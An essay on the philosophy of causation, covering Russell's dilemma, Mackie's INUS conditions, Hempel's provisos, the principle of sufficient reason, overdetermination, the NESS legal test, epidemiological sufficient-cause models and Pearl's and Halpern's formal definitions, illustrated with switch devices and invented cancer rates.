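After someone puts a penny in a ticket machine, an earthquake may overturn the machine before the ticket comes out, however short the interval. The penny therefore does not guarantee the ticket, and we have to add the condition that nothing in the surroundings interferes. But the more of the surroundings we include, the less likely it is that the same conditions will ever occur again, and once we include everything, the chance is almost nil.

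If conditions are independent and each is as likely to hold as not, ten of them will hold together about once in a thousand trials, and thirty about once in a billion. Many real conditions hold nearly all the time, but every condition that sometimes fails makes the whole set rarer.

Jovanović and Lazarević (2025), in *How Causal Realism Survived Russell's Attack*, state the result as a dilemma. A cause described broadly, without its circumstances, can recur but does not guarantee its effect. If we include all the circumstances, the cause guarantees its effect, but the law connecting them has no further cases to apply to.

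Hobbes could deny that there is an interval between cause and effect. He held that an effect occurs at the instant its cause becomes complete, which leaves no time for an earthquake to intervene. The complete cause then still guarantees its effect, but it is now the state of the levers and the ticket at the moment the ticket comes out, rather than the dropping of a penny. A traveller could not know that complete cause before getting his ticket.

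The dilemma does not refute Hobbes, because he makes a claim about each single event, and a set of conditions can guarantee an effect even if the set occurs only once. Russell's argument does remove the usual evidence that conditions are sufficient. We normally learn this by seeing the effect follow them repeatedly, which is impossible if the conditions never recur.

Russell thought that science could succeed without stating complete causes, because successful sciences look for equations instead. "Bodies fall" is a crude regularity, and physicists want to know how fast they fall. That depends on the shape of the body and the density of the air. In a vacuum it still depends on latitude and altitude, and in theory on the positions of the sun and moon. As the science improves, it takes more conditions into account. The equation stays the same from case to case. It gives each body's acceleration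 from the arrangement of all the bodies, whatever that arrangement is, so astronomers can test it on a planetary arrangement that will never occur again.

This restores generality without requiring any cause to recur. The list is no shorter, because the astronomer still has to put the arrangement into the equation, but we can now see which items make too little difference to matter. Russell points out that we are lucky that gravity weakens with distance. If it increased in proportion to distance, the most remote stars would affect the planets most, and the world might be just as regular as it is now, but we could never discover that regularity.

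The theory of relativity, which Russell does not bring in, sets a limit to how far the list must reach. If no influence travels faster than light, then to guarantee what happens at the ticket machine one second from now, a list need only cover what lies within about 300,000 kilometres. That is most of the way to the moon. A list dated one year earlier would have to cover everything within a light year, so a list that reaches further back must also reach further out. (In Bohmian mechanics even this limit fails, because the setting of a distant instrument can matter at once.)

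### Making do with a shorter list

Mackie answers Russell's argument with the idea of a *causal field*, the range of cases within which we are looking for a difference. Mackie points out that "What causes influenza?" can mean several things. Someone may be asking what distinguishes people who get influenza from people who don't, or why only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill. In the second question, exposure is part of the field, so it cannot be the answer.

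For the fire, the field is the history of this house, and the experts want to know why it caught fire on this occasion and not on others. Mackie holds that the short circuit and its accompanying conditions need only be sufficient within this field. The list of conditions therefore does not have to include the absence of a nuclear explosion that destroys the earth just after the short circuit. Such an explosion would have prevented the house fire, but it would also take us outside the field.

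Mackie gives up the unconditional guarantee. He also grants that the choice between treating a feature as a condition and treating it as part of the field is generally arbitrary, as long as we don't treat it as both. Someone who wants to know whether the fire *had* to happen could fairly object that he has only moved most of the conditions into the field. But the move makes sense for someone looking for the cause of a particular fire, because whatever is true of the house every day cannot explain why it burned on this one.

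Mackie also thinks that most of our causal knowledge is incomplete. For example, we know that eating sweets causes tooth decay. We also know that sweets are not enough, because some people have very resistant teeth, and that teeth can decay in other ways. We know that there are other conditions which, together with sweets, are enough to cause decay, but we can only partly specify them. Mackie calls such generalisations "elliptical or gappy causal laws".

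His example of how we learn such laws is a piece of blue litmus paper that turns red when an experimenter dips it in a liquid. As far as she can see, nothing else that might matter changed at the time. Suppose some combination of the factors she is considering is both necessary and sufficient for the change of colour. That combination was incomplete before the dipping and complete afterwards, so the dipping must have supplied a part of it. She can conclude this without knowing what the other parts are.

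This account explains well how people can know causes without long lists of conditions, and why Russell's argument does not worry fire investigators. But it cannot support Hobbes, because the experimenter assumes at the start that a complete cause of the change exists.

Jovanović and Lazarević prefer a reply from the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed causation by asking what would have happened without the cause, much as we tested whether the short circuit was needed. When someone presses the button on a working coffee machine and gets a coffee, there would have been no coffee without the press. This is true even though pressing the button would not have been enough if the machine had been unplugged or broken. Jovanović and Lazarević argue that this analysis escapes Russell's dilemma. It does succeed as a defence of causation, but it replaces a sufficient condition with a needed one,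 which does not guarantee the effect.

### Hempel's provisos

Carl Hempel, whose view of chance and explanation Papineau rejected, had long held that scientists explain and predict events by deducing them from laws and particular conditions. Late in life he saw a gap in this account and wrote a paper about it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel* mentions as a sign that he was willing to reconsider earlier positions.

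Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, describes a bar magnet broken in two. The theory of magnetism implies that both halves are magnets, so if we hang them close together at the same height on long threads, we expect them to swing into a straight line. But they won't if there is a strong draught or another magnetic field nearby, and if the bar was very hot when it broke, the halves may not be magnets. The theory does not rule out any of this, so to deduce that the halves will line up, we also have to assume that nothing else is affecting them. Hempel calls this assumption a *proviso*.

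He finds the same gap in astronomy. Newton's law of gravitation gives the pull between two stars that orbit each other. But to work out how the stars will move, an astronomer needs the total force on each, and so has to assume that gravity is the only force acting. This assumption excludes friction, electric and magnetic forces, and radiation pressure, as well as influences that no physicist believes in, such as those of angels. Here one equation can express the whole proviso, by setting the total force on each star equal to the gravitational pull of the other. The equation serves the same purpose as Mill's single negative condition. But we cannot learn from Newton's laws whether it is true of these two stars.

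A proviso therefore requires that the astronomer has included every factor that affects the outcome, known or unknown, so using all the available evidence is not enough. Making the prediction only probable does not remove the need for provisos. The theory of magnetism contains no figure for how often draughts disturb hanging magnets, and Hempel doubts that any scientific theory provides such probabilities without further provisos.

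When a prediction fails, scientists can decide that either the theory or the proviso was wrong. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from its predicted path. Astronomers kept Newton's theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. The physicist Robert Millikan made a similar move with less success. He measured the electric charge on tiny oil drops and found that it was always a whole-number multiple of one smallest charge. Felix Ehrenhaft repeatedly found smaller charges. Millikan suggested that dust, evaporation or a weakening battery might have spoiled Ehrenhaft's measurements, but Ehrenhaft took great care to exclude such disturbances and still found smaller charges. Nobody fully explained his results, but others could not generally reproduce them, and Millikan's value held up in quite different applications.

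Hobbes reasoned in the same way when he held that if an effect fails to occur, something it needed must have been missing. He accepted this in every case, whereas Hempel warns that scientists cannot always blame a theory's failures on some unspecified disturbance, because a theory that nobody would ever count as mistaken would predict nothing.

### Shielded systems

People can sometimes shorten the list of conditions by changing the physical situation rather than how they describe it. For example, a physicist counting rare subatomic events shields her detector from cosmic rays, so she does not need to list the absence of each ray as a condition.

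Russell calls a system *relatively isolated* for a period if, within a stated margin of error, it will behave in the same way whatever the rest of the universe is like. He calls it *practically isolated* if some states of the rest of the universe would change its behavior by more than that margin, but we have reason to believe that they do not occur. A system can be isolated in one respect and not in another. The earth is relatively isolated with respect to falling bodies, but not with respect to tides, because the moon affects them.

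Inside a well-shielded system, a short list of conditions can be sufficient and can also recur, so Russell's dilemma is much weaker. Engineers build computers to be systems of this kind. But the list guarantees the effect only for a certain period and within a margin of error, and it has to include the shielding itself. We also need to know what to shield against. As Hempel notes, researchers work this out from existing scientific knowledge, which doesn't help with an influence nobody has heard of.

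Russell thought it lucky when two events form an isolated system, and he gave such systems no place in a finished science. Ross and Spurrett (2007), in *Notions of Cause*, connect this with his belief that scientists ultimately aim at laws of the widest possible scope. They contrast him with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who calls the world "dappled" and doubts that the sciences add up to a single unified account of it. If she is right, there may be no wider law to find, and an isolated system may be more than a step towards one. Either way, the short list of conditions works because the system is shielded from outside influences, and an event such as an earthquake can still break that shielding.

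### The principle of sufficient reason

However short a list of conditions is, we can ask what caused each one. Mackie's method for finding causes already assumes that each has a cause. In a footnote, he quotes the philosopher Konrad Marc-Wogau, who points out that the reasoning presupposes that any event that occurs "must have sufficient reason to occur".

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz named the general form of this assumption the *principle of sufficient reason*. In the *Monadology* (1714), he wrote that no fact can be real, and no statement true, without a sufficient reason why it is so and not otherwise, though he added that we usually cannot know these reasons. Baruch Spinoza had already held in his *Ethics* (1677) that there must be a cause or reason why each thing exists or does not exist.

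The principle covers events, as Hobbes's claim does, but also the laws of nature and the fact that anything exists at all. A reason also need not be a cause. Euclid's proof gives the reason there is no largest prime number, but nothing caused that fact.

The principle starts a regress. The wire shorted because its insulation had cracked. The insulation had cracked because the wire ran beside a hot pipe, and the wire ran there because an electrician chose the shortest route. Each step also had many other conditions, each with its own history. Leibniz accepted this consequence and wrote that infinitely many shapes and motions, present and past, entered into the cause of his writing that very passage. On his view, the analysis of such a fact never ends, so even God does not see its end and sees only how the whole series is connected.

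If determinism is true, the state of the house and its surroundings just before ignition was enough for the fire, however that state arose, so the regress does not weaken the guarantee. We need to go further back only to explain the state itself, or to show, as Hobbes did, that the fire was inevitable long before it started.

Leibniz thought that even an infinite history would leave something unexplained. He imagined a geometry book copied from an earlier copy, which was copied from one before it, and so on without end. We could explain each copy by the one before it, but we would still not know why there was such a book at all. He concluded that the reason for the whole series must lie outside it, in a God who exists necessarily and chose to create the best of all possible worlds. Spinoza held that God is the only substance rather than a being outside the world, that this substance exists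 necessarily, and that everything else follows from it.

In Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, a speaker objects that if he had explained each of twenty particles of matter, it would be unreasonable to ask him for the cause of all twenty. That seems right when the explanations lie outside the group. It is less convincing for the geometry books, because explaining each book only by another one doesn't explain why anybody wrote about geometry in the first place. There may, however, be no explanation for that.

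### Would anything be left to chance?

The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) that the principle has a consequence few people will accept. Call a truth *contingent* if it could have been false, as "the house burned" presumably could. His argument, slightly rearranged, is this:

1. Join all the contingent truths into one enormous truth, P. P is contingent, because it would have been false if any part of it had been false.
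2. By the principle of sufficient reason, some truth S is the sufficient reason for P.
3. A sufficient reason guarantees what it explains, so it is impossible for S to be true and P false.
4. If S is necessary, then P is necessary too, which contradicts the first step.
5. If S is contingent, then S is a part of P. In explaining P it would have to explain itself, and no contingent truth can do that.
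6. So if the principle is true, there are no contingent truths.

Van Inwagen takes this as a reason to reject the principle. The fourth step uses a premise that Hobbes lacked in his dispute with Bramhall, that the cause is itself necessary. A first reason that could not have been otherwise satisfies this premise, and everything that follows from that reason is then also necessary.

Spinoza accepted this and wrote that nothing in nature is contingent. Leibniz tried to avoid it by holding that reasons can "incline without necessitating", which amounts to denying the third step. This position is consistent, and Anscombe said something similar about causes. But it creates a problem for anyone who came to the principle from Hobbes. If S could have been true without P, then the reason for everything was not sufficient in Hobbes's sense, and the whole series lacks the guarantee it depends on.

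Someone who agrees with Hume can instead object to the second step, arguing that if every contingent truth has its own reason somewhere in an endless series, P may need no further reason. This objection applies the principle to each part of P but not to P itself, even though P is also a truth.

### A present-day defence, and brute facts

Michael Della Rocca defends the principle in his 2010 paper *PSR*, starting from arguments that most people accept. If equal weights hang at equal distances on the two arms of a balance, we expect it to stay level, because there would be no reason for it to tip one way rather than the other. Philosophers rule out possibilities on similar grounds in many debates. For example, they find it hard to believe that one tablet could be soluble in water and another not if the two were exactly alike in their make-up and surroundings, because nothing would explain the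 difference.

Della Rocca then asks why we should not reason the same way about existence. If we do, we get the principle of sufficient reason, since a thing that existed for no reason would be just as inexplicable as a balance that tipped for no reason. Anyone who accepts the other arguments but rejects this one has to explain what makes existence different. Treating existence differently without a reason would assume that some things need no reason, which is the point in dispute.

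The challenge is serious, but it can be answered at least in part. We trust the argument about the balance because we know a good deal about balances, including that the laws governing them are the same for left and right. Where we lack such knowledge, or have contrary evidence, the argument is much weaker. Two radioactive atoms of the same kind can be alike in every respect that physicists know of, yet one decays today and the other next year. On a collapse interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing accounts for the difference. So one can, without being arbitrary, accept arguments of this type where experience supports them and leave the question of existence open.

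The alternative is that the series of reasons stops at a *brute fact*, one that has no explanation. Shamik Dasgupta, another present-day defender of the principle, suggests that it could stop less arbitrarily, at facts that are not the sort that could have an explanation, such as facts about what it is to be a certain kind of thing. If he is right, asking why these facts hold is like asking what caused a truth of arithmetic, and the principle applies only to other facts.

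Mill stopped at what he called *permanent causes*, such as the sun, the earth and the earth's rotation. They had existed throughout human experience, and he thought we could not explain why these causes existed and no others, or why they were arranged as they were. He also held that only what begins to exist needs a cause. Mill described permanent causes as the last step that *we* can reach, which leaves open whether there is a further one. He was right to be cautious, because astronomers now trace the sun and the planets to a cloud of gas and dust that collapsed about four and a half billion years ago. This gives us a reason to keep asking why, though there is no proof that every such question has an answer.

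## Several sufficient sets for one effect

A complete set of conditions can be sufficient for an effect without being necessary, because other sets would also produce it. The short circuit and its accompanying conditions were enough to set the house on fire, but a stove tipped over beside a curtain or an arsonist with a can of petrol would also have been enough.

This is not a problem for Hobbes's definition of an entire cause as long as only one combination is present. But if a stove had tipped over at the same moment as the short circuit, neither combination would have met the definition, because the house would still have burned if only one of the two had happened. The two combinations taken together would not have met it either, because they include things that were not necessary for the fire. So nothing that evening would have met Hobbes's definition, even though each combination was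 enough to burn the house down.

### Mackie's formula

Mackie's account allows for alternatives from the start. Let A be the short circuit, B the flammable material near it and C the absence of a sprinkler, and pretend that these three are enough for a fire. If no two of them are enough, they form a *minimal sufficient set*, a sufficient set that stops being sufficient when we remove any member. Let DEF and GHI be the minimal sets for the stove and the arsonist. If there are no other ways for the house to catch fire, then it burns if and only if

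ABC or DEF or GHI.

The "if" holds because each set is sufficient. The "only if" depends on the assumption Marc-Wogau pointed out, that the house never burns unless some sufficient set is complete.

Mackie calls the short circuit in this formula an *INUS condition*, meaning an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. The short circuit alone would not start a fire, and B and C would not start one without it. ABC together is enough to start a fire but is not required, because DEF would also start one. Mackie suggests that when people name the cause of an event, they often mean an INUS condition that was present together with the rest of its set.

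"Necessary" here means only that B and C are not enough by themselves. A lighted match dropped in the same place might also have been sufficient when combined with them. Some INUS conditions, however, belong to every sufficient set. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives the example of the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, which is a component of every sufficient set for the disease but is never sufficient by itself.

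### Three switches

A simple device can have a short and complete list of the ways to make it fire, although nobody can list every way for a house to burn. One such device has three switches, A, B and C, and fires when at least two are on. Its minimal sufficient sets are AB, AC and BC. The set ABC is sufficient but not minimal, because any one switch can be removed and the other two are still sufficient. Each switch is an INUS condition of the firing.

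When A and B are on and C is off, only one set is complete, and both of its switches are needed for the device to fire. When all three are on, all three pairs are complete sets, and no single switch is needed because turning one off leaves a complete pair. An investigator who turned off one switch at a time would find that none made a difference. She would have to turn off two together to see that they matter. Researchers who remove parts of a neural network one at a time can be misled in the same way when the remaining parts are enough to produce the effect.

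A device with 21 switches that fires when a majority are on has 352,716 minimal sufficient sets, one for each choice of 11 switches. A similar device with 101 switches has about 2 × 10²⁹. Yet the rule "it fires when more than half the switches are on" describes both devices exactly. The list is long because the rule is written out as a series of alternatives, not because the device is complicated. A complete list of sufficient sets can therefore be correct but useless.

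### Overdetermination

Philosophers call an effect *overdetermined* when more than one sufficient set is complete on the same occasion, as when all three of the device's switches are on. Did switch A cause the device to fire in that case?

In his 1965 paper, Mackie requires more of a cause than being an INUS condition. The condition and the rest of its set must have been present, and every minimal sufficient set without that condition must have been incomplete. Switch A fails the last requirement because BC was complete. Switches B and C fail for the same reason, so on his account no single switch caused the device to fire.

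Mackie accepts results of this kind. He thinks that if two bullets pass through a man's heart simultaneously, we would hesitate to say that either one caused his death. The same is true when lightning and a tramp's cigarette butt set fire to the straw in a barn at the same time and place. He thinks our ordinary concept of a cause does not settle such cases, so we may decide how to use the word.

In other cases with two complete sets, the same event belongs to both. Mackie describes a cricketer who is a good batsman and also the wicket-keeper, the fielder who stands behind the opposing batsman. He is injured during a match and cannot bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. The loss of his batting would have been enough to lose the match, and so would the dropped catch. Because the injury belongs to both sets, the team would have won without it, and Mackie counts it as a cause.

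### The legal test

It is harder to doubt that an unneeded condition is a cause when someone has to answer for the result. Suppose a company's three directors vote on whether to sell a product they know to be dangerous. Two votes are enough, all three vote in favour, and the product injures a customer. Each director can truthfully say that the sale would have gone ahead without her vote. If the law held people responsible only for needed conditions, all three would escape liability, but if only two had voted in favour, both would be liable because each vote would have been needed.

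In 1985, the American legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different test, under which a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS). *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recommends the test to the Scottish courts and traces it to Mackie and to the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who had developed a nearly identical one. Fumerton and Kress (2001) report that many scholars consider Wright's version an improvement on Hart and Honoré's.

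The first and second directors' votes were together sufficient, and the first director's vote was necessary to that set. Her vote is therefore a cause, even though the other two votes would also have been enough, because a cause needs to be necessary to only one sufficient set. By the same reasoning, all three votes are causes. In effect, the test drops Mackie's requirement that the alternative sets be absent.

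This seems the right choice for a court, though it means that on a board of 21, a director who joined a unanimous vote is as much a cause as one who voted with an eleven-to-ten majority. A court that wants to treat them differently can do so only when deciding how much each should pay.

### Pre-emption

In overdetermination, two sets are complete and neither has priority. In *pre-emption*, one process produces the effect and so prevents another from producing it. In Mackie's example, Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they had not, their boss would have sent other members of his gang to do it. Smith and Jones caused the crime, although it would have happened without them.

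Strevens (2007) argues in *Mackie Remixed* that the INUS account handles such cases better than Mackie realised. Mackie counted Smith and Jones's action as a cause in 1965 but had changed his mind by 1974, according to Strevens. In Strevens's example, a prince breaks a jar by throwing a cannonball at it. The sultan's mother stands ready with a second ball and would certainly have broken the jar if the prince had failed.

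To test whether the throw was needed, we have to imagine that the prince did not throw, in which case the sultan's mother throws and the jar breaks anyway. For the INUS test, we instead list some true conditions that together entail that the jar breaks, such as the prince's throw, a clear path for the ball, and a jar standing at the end of it. We cross out the throw without adding that it did not happen. The remaining conditions no longer entail that the jar breaks, so the throw was a cause. We can leave the sultan's mother off the list because a sufficient set need not describe everything in the scene.

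Suppose that both throw accurately and the prince's ball arrives first. A list that made the mother's throw a cause would have to include the conditions that she threw, that her ball had a clear path, and that the jar was in place when her ball arrived. The last condition is false because the prince's ball had already broken the jar. Strevens concludes that no list of true conditions makes her throw a cause, which is the answer we want.

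But we can find one by replacing the last item with "when her ball arrived, the jar was in place or already broken". This is true, and together with her throw and the clear path it entails that the jar ends up broken. If we remove her throw, the rest no longer entails this, because a jar that nobody hits could stay in place. Her throw therefore passes the test as stated, although her ball never touched the jar.

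The new item is obviously a cheat, since a jar's already being broken plays no part in how a cannonball breaks it. But that objection relies on knowing how the jar came to break. Strevens's full account uses such knowledge by requiring every item on the list to describe something that causally influenced the effect, a law by which it did so, or a background condition for that law. Wright also requires more than logical sufficiency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), his sufficient set must fall under a causal law.

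The same difficulty arises without pre-emption. Suppose factory hooters sound in Manchester every day at five o'clock and at no other time. Workers in London, who cannot hear them, stop work a moment later, when their own hooters sound. The arrangements in London are not sufficient on their own for the Londoners to stop, but they are sufficient together with the Manchester hooters. The Manchester hooters are therefore an INUS condition of the Londoners' stopping, though they do not cause it.

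One repair is to remove redundant entries from the formula. We can delete the Manchester entry because the entry for "five o'clock, with the London arrangements in place" covers all the same cases, as well as the days when the Manchester hooters are broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this method to Graßhoff and May, and notes that it requires each effect to have at least two alternative causes. It also reports a more general problem that Andreas and Günther raised in 2024 for a leading theory of this type and for their own. Such a theory can avoid relying on causal notions or be applied to the standard problem cases, but not both.

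That one effect can have several sufficient sets counts against defining causation by sufficiency alone. It matters less to an investigator, who can often find out which process produced the effect. In an example Mackie takes from the philosopher Michael Scriven, a man's condition at four o'clock guarantees a stroke just before five and death at five. At ten to five he has an unrelated heart attack and dies of that instead, coincidentally also at five. A doctor who knew only the two sufficient sets could not tell which one killed him without examining his heart.

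### Causes that add up to more than 100 per cent

Epidemiologists cannot usually follow each patient's illness in this way, so they compare groups. Many use the model Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976, in which each minimal sufficient set is called a *sufficient cause* and its members are called *component causes*. Diagrams show a sufficient cause as a pie and its components as slices. A disease typically has several sufficient causes, and the same component can appear in more than one.

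The components of a causal pie need not act at the same time. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) describe a person whose head injury permanently disturbs her balance. Years later she falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The old injury, the ice, the wind, her shoes and the lack of a handrail may all belong to one pie. A handrail could have prevented this fracture even if nobody knew the other components, which is why public health can succeed with incomplete knowledge of causes.

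Rothman and Greenland also give invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year:

| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

Suppose smoking and drinking cause all of the differences. People who do both have 12 cases. Without smoking they would have had 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12, or 75%. Without drinking they would have had 4, so drinking accounts for 8, or 67%. The two shares add up to 142%.

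We can see why by sorting the cases into pies. Suppose neither habit ever prevents a cancer and nobody completes two pies at once. Then 1 of the 12 cases needs neither habit, 3 need only smoking, 2 need only drinking, and 6 need both. It is correct to count the 6 in both smoking's share and drinking's, because those patients would have avoided cancer by giving up either habit.

People who forget this make bad inferences. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that occupational exposures might account for as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the shares due to other causes, such as smoking, diet and alcohol, and objected that much less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland point out that this argument assumes each case has a single cause. The 40% estimate may still have been too high, but the critics' subtraction could not show that. *What Does the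 Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar inference about breast cancer, in which people conclude that 75% of the disease is unexplained because the major known risk factors have a share of about 25%.

Arguments about genes and environment have the same flaw. Certain strains of fowl develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will conclude that the trait is genetic, because only one strain develops it. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, will conclude that diet causes it. Every case depends entirely on both the strain and the diet, and Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to attribute a share to each.

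If a health authority wants shares that add up to 100%, it can divide the cases among whole pies rather than components. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes weights of this kind. In the invented example, pies with both smoking and drinking would get 50%, those with smoking but not drinking 25%, those with drinking but not smoking about 17%, and those with neither about 8%.

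### Why data rarely identify the sets

We could sort the 12 cases only because we assumed that neither habit ever protects anyone. In general, a pie may require that a person smokes, require that she does not, or leave smoking out, and the same three possibilities apply to drinking. This gives nine types of pie, but the data contain only four groups of people and so only four rates. *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* makes this comparison and concludes that, without the assumption, the data cannot identify the general model. The gap grows as factors are added, and with ten factors there are 59,049 types of pie but only 1,024 groups.

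Even perfect knowledge of what would happen to one person under every combination of factors may not be enough. VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, give an example that we can restate with a new device. It fires when exactly one of switches B and C is on, whatever the position of A, and also when all three are on. These are two possible accounts of it:

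- It fires if A and B are on, or B is on and C is off, or C is on and B is off.
- It fires if A and C are on, or B is on and C is off, or C is on and B is off.

Both accounts give the correct result for all eight arrangements of the switches. But A works with B in the first account and with C in the second. If all three switches are on and the device fires, we cannot tell from experiments with the switches which pair made it fire. We would have to open the case and look at the wiring.

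Data can sometimes show that two factors belong to the same pie. VanderWeele and Richardson credit tests for this to earlier work by VanderWeele and James Robins. In a simple test, if no pie contains both smoking and drinking, then anyone who smokes, drinks and gets cancer completes a pie that leaves out at least one of the habits, and would have got cancer with the other habit alone. So the rate among people with both habits cannot exceed the sum of the rates for smoking alone and drinking alone. In the invented table, 12 is greater than 4 plus 3, so at least some of the cancers among people with both habits require both. This reasoning holds even if smoking or drinking protects some people. The test does not identify the pie's other components, and two factors that fail it may still share a pie.

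*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* concludes that Rothman's model matters more for thinking about causes than for inferring them from data. That seems fair about listing the pies, but it seems to undervalue the model a little, since the model also explains why the shares overlap.

### How often a cause is needed, and how often it is enough

An investigator who cannot list the sufficient sets can still ask how often a given cause is needed and how often it is enough. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined three probabilities for this purpose, which Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how to estimate. For a treatment and an effect, they are:

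- The *probability of necessity* (PN). Among cases where the treatment and the effect both occurred, this is the proportion in which the effect would not have occurred without the treatment.
- The *probability of sufficiency* (PS). Among cases where neither occurred, this is the proportion in which the treatment would have produced the effect.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS). Among all cases, this is the proportion in which the effect would occur with the treatment and would not occur without it.

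We can calculate all three for the original device, which fires when at least two of its three switches are on. Suppose each switch is on half the time, independently of the others. Whether the device fires depends on switch A only when exactly one of B and C is on. That happens half the time, so the PNS for A is ½. When A is on and the device fires, there are three equally likely cases: only B is also on, only C is, or both are. A is needed in the first two, so its PN is ⅔. Similar reasoning about the cases where A is off and the device does not fire gives a PS of ⅔.

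This calculation uses the wiring. In a medical trial, researchers see each patient either with the treatment or without it, so they never observe the combination that PNS counts. Suppose the effect occurs in 90% of treated patients and 30% of untreated ones, and that the researchers assigned the treatment at random. The patients fall into four groups, according to how they would respond. Two extreme ways of dividing them fit the results:

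| How the patient would respond | Lowest PNS | Highest PNS |
|---|---|---|
| Effect with or without treatment | 30% | 20% |
| Effect only with treatment | 60% | 70% |
| Effect only without treatment | 0% | 10% |
| No effect either way | 10% | 0% |

In both columns the first two rows add up to 90%, the rate with treatment, and the first and third add up to 30%, the rate without it. The PNS is the second row. It cannot be below 60%, because at most 30% of patients have the effect either way, and the other treated patients who have it must owe it to the treatment. It cannot be above 70%, because 30% of patients have the effect without treatment. So PNS lies between 0.6 and 0.7. In general,

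max(0, *p* − *q*) ≤ PNS ≤ min(*p*, 1 − *q*),

where *p* is the rate of the effect with treatment and *q* the rate without it. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow this range without further assumptions or other data.

The most common further assumption is *monotonicity*, the assumption that the treatment never prevents the effect in anyone. This makes the third row zero and leaves only the left-hand column, so PNS is exactly *p* − *q*, or 0.6. PN, which otherwise lies between 0.67 and 0.78, becomes 0.67, and PS, otherwise between 0.86 and 1, becomes 0.86. The assumption is reasonable for the switches, since turning one on never stops the device from firing. It is riskier for a drug, which may cure most patients and harm a few, and the trial alone cannot rule out such harm.

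Knowing more about the causes can also narrow the range. Suppose half the patients carry a certain gene. Among carriers, the effect occurs in 100% of those treated and 50% of those untreated. Among non-carriers, the figures are 80% and 10%. The overall rates are still 90% and 30%, but the formula gives a PNS of exactly 0.5 for carriers and between 0.7 and 0.8 for non-carriers. The PNS for all patients therefore lies between 0.6 and 0.65. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops methods for using incomplete causal knowledge to tighten such bounds.

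Tian and Pearl report that courts have often held a defendant responsible for a disease if exposure more than doubles the risk of it. If exposed and unexposed people are otherwise comparable, PN is at least 1 − *q*/*p*, which is more than one half whenever *p* is more than twice *q*. More than doubling the risk therefore shows that the exposure was more likely than not needed for the plaintiff's illness. But PN can also exceed one half when the risk rises by less. If exposure raises the risk from 20% to 30%, PN could be anywhere from one third to one, so a court that dismisses the claim may be dismissing a valid one. And because PN is the probability that the exposure was *needed*, it also fails to identify causes in the overdetermined cases that the NESS test was meant to handle.

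All of this assumes that each patient has a definite outcome with the treatment and a definite outcome without it. If a patient's true chance of recovery is 0.4, and no further fact would change it, that patient belongs in none of the four rows.

### Halpern's definitions

Pearl's probabilities describe groups of cases. For single events, Pearl claimed that causal models could formalize the idea behind the NESS test, according to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021). The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who worked with Pearl on the problem, defines actual causes and sufficient causes separately in his book *Actual Causality* (2016).

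A causal model in this sense is a set of variables with an equation for each, stating how it depends on the others. A *context* fixes whatever the model takes as given from outside, such as which switches people have turned on. In the version Halpern came to prefer, a set of conditions is an *actual cause* of an effect if

1. the conditions and the effect both occurred;
2. the effect would not have occurred if the conditions had been different and, where necessary, we had held some other variables at the values they actually had;
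3. no smaller part of the set meets the second requirement.

A set of conditions is a *sufficient cause* of an effect if (1) the conditions and the effect both occurred, (2) at least one of the conditions is an actual cause of the effect or part of one, (3) bringing about the conditions produces the effect in every context, and (4) no smaller set of these conditions meets the first three requirements.

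If 15 of the device's 21 switches are on, we must turn off five, leaving ten, to stop it firing. Any five of the 15 are therefore an actual cause. To guarantee that it fires whatever the other switches do, we need 11 on, so any 11 of the 15 are a sufficient cause. This firing has 3,003 actual causes and 1,365 sufficient causes. Hobbes wanted a single list that was enough as a whole and in which every item was needed. He gets that list if exactly 11 switches are on, because each of the 11 is then an actual cause by itself, and the 11 together are the only sufficient cause. Each additional switch that is on adds one switch to the size of an actual cause, while a sufficient cause still has 11.

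The second requirement also handles the two cannonballs. Suppose the model has variables for each throw, for whether each ball hits the jar, and for whether the jar breaks. The mother's ball did not hit the jar. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose the prince did not throw, the jar survives, so his throw was an actual cause. If we suppose instead that the mother did not throw, the prince's ball still breaks the jar, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so her throw was not an actual cause.

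This is the right answer, but we obtained it by giving the model a separate variable for each hit and an equation in which the first hit prevents the second. In a cruder model, with variables only for the two throws and the breaking, the throws have identical roles and each is only part of a joint cause. Someone therefore has to know which ball arrived first and build that into the model before applying the definition.

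Whether a cause is sufficient also depends on the model. Turning on 11 switches makes the device fire in every context the model contains. But if the model has no variable for the battery, for instance because the causal field includes a working battery, the model contains no context in which the battery is flat.

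## How much causal detail an explanation needs

Suppose an investigator obtained a full list of the conditions that guaranteed the house fire. She could then prove that the house had to burn. Philosophers disagree about whether she would also have explained the fire, and whether her explanation would be any better than that of the experts who blamed a short circuit.

### Explaining by deducing

The case for completeness begins with Hempel's *deductive-nomological* model ("nomological" means "involving laws"), in which an explanation is a valid deductive argument that the event occurred. Its premises must be true, and at least one must be a law of nature that the argument needs. For the fire, the premises would list the conditions that together guaranteed it, along with the laws of combustion.

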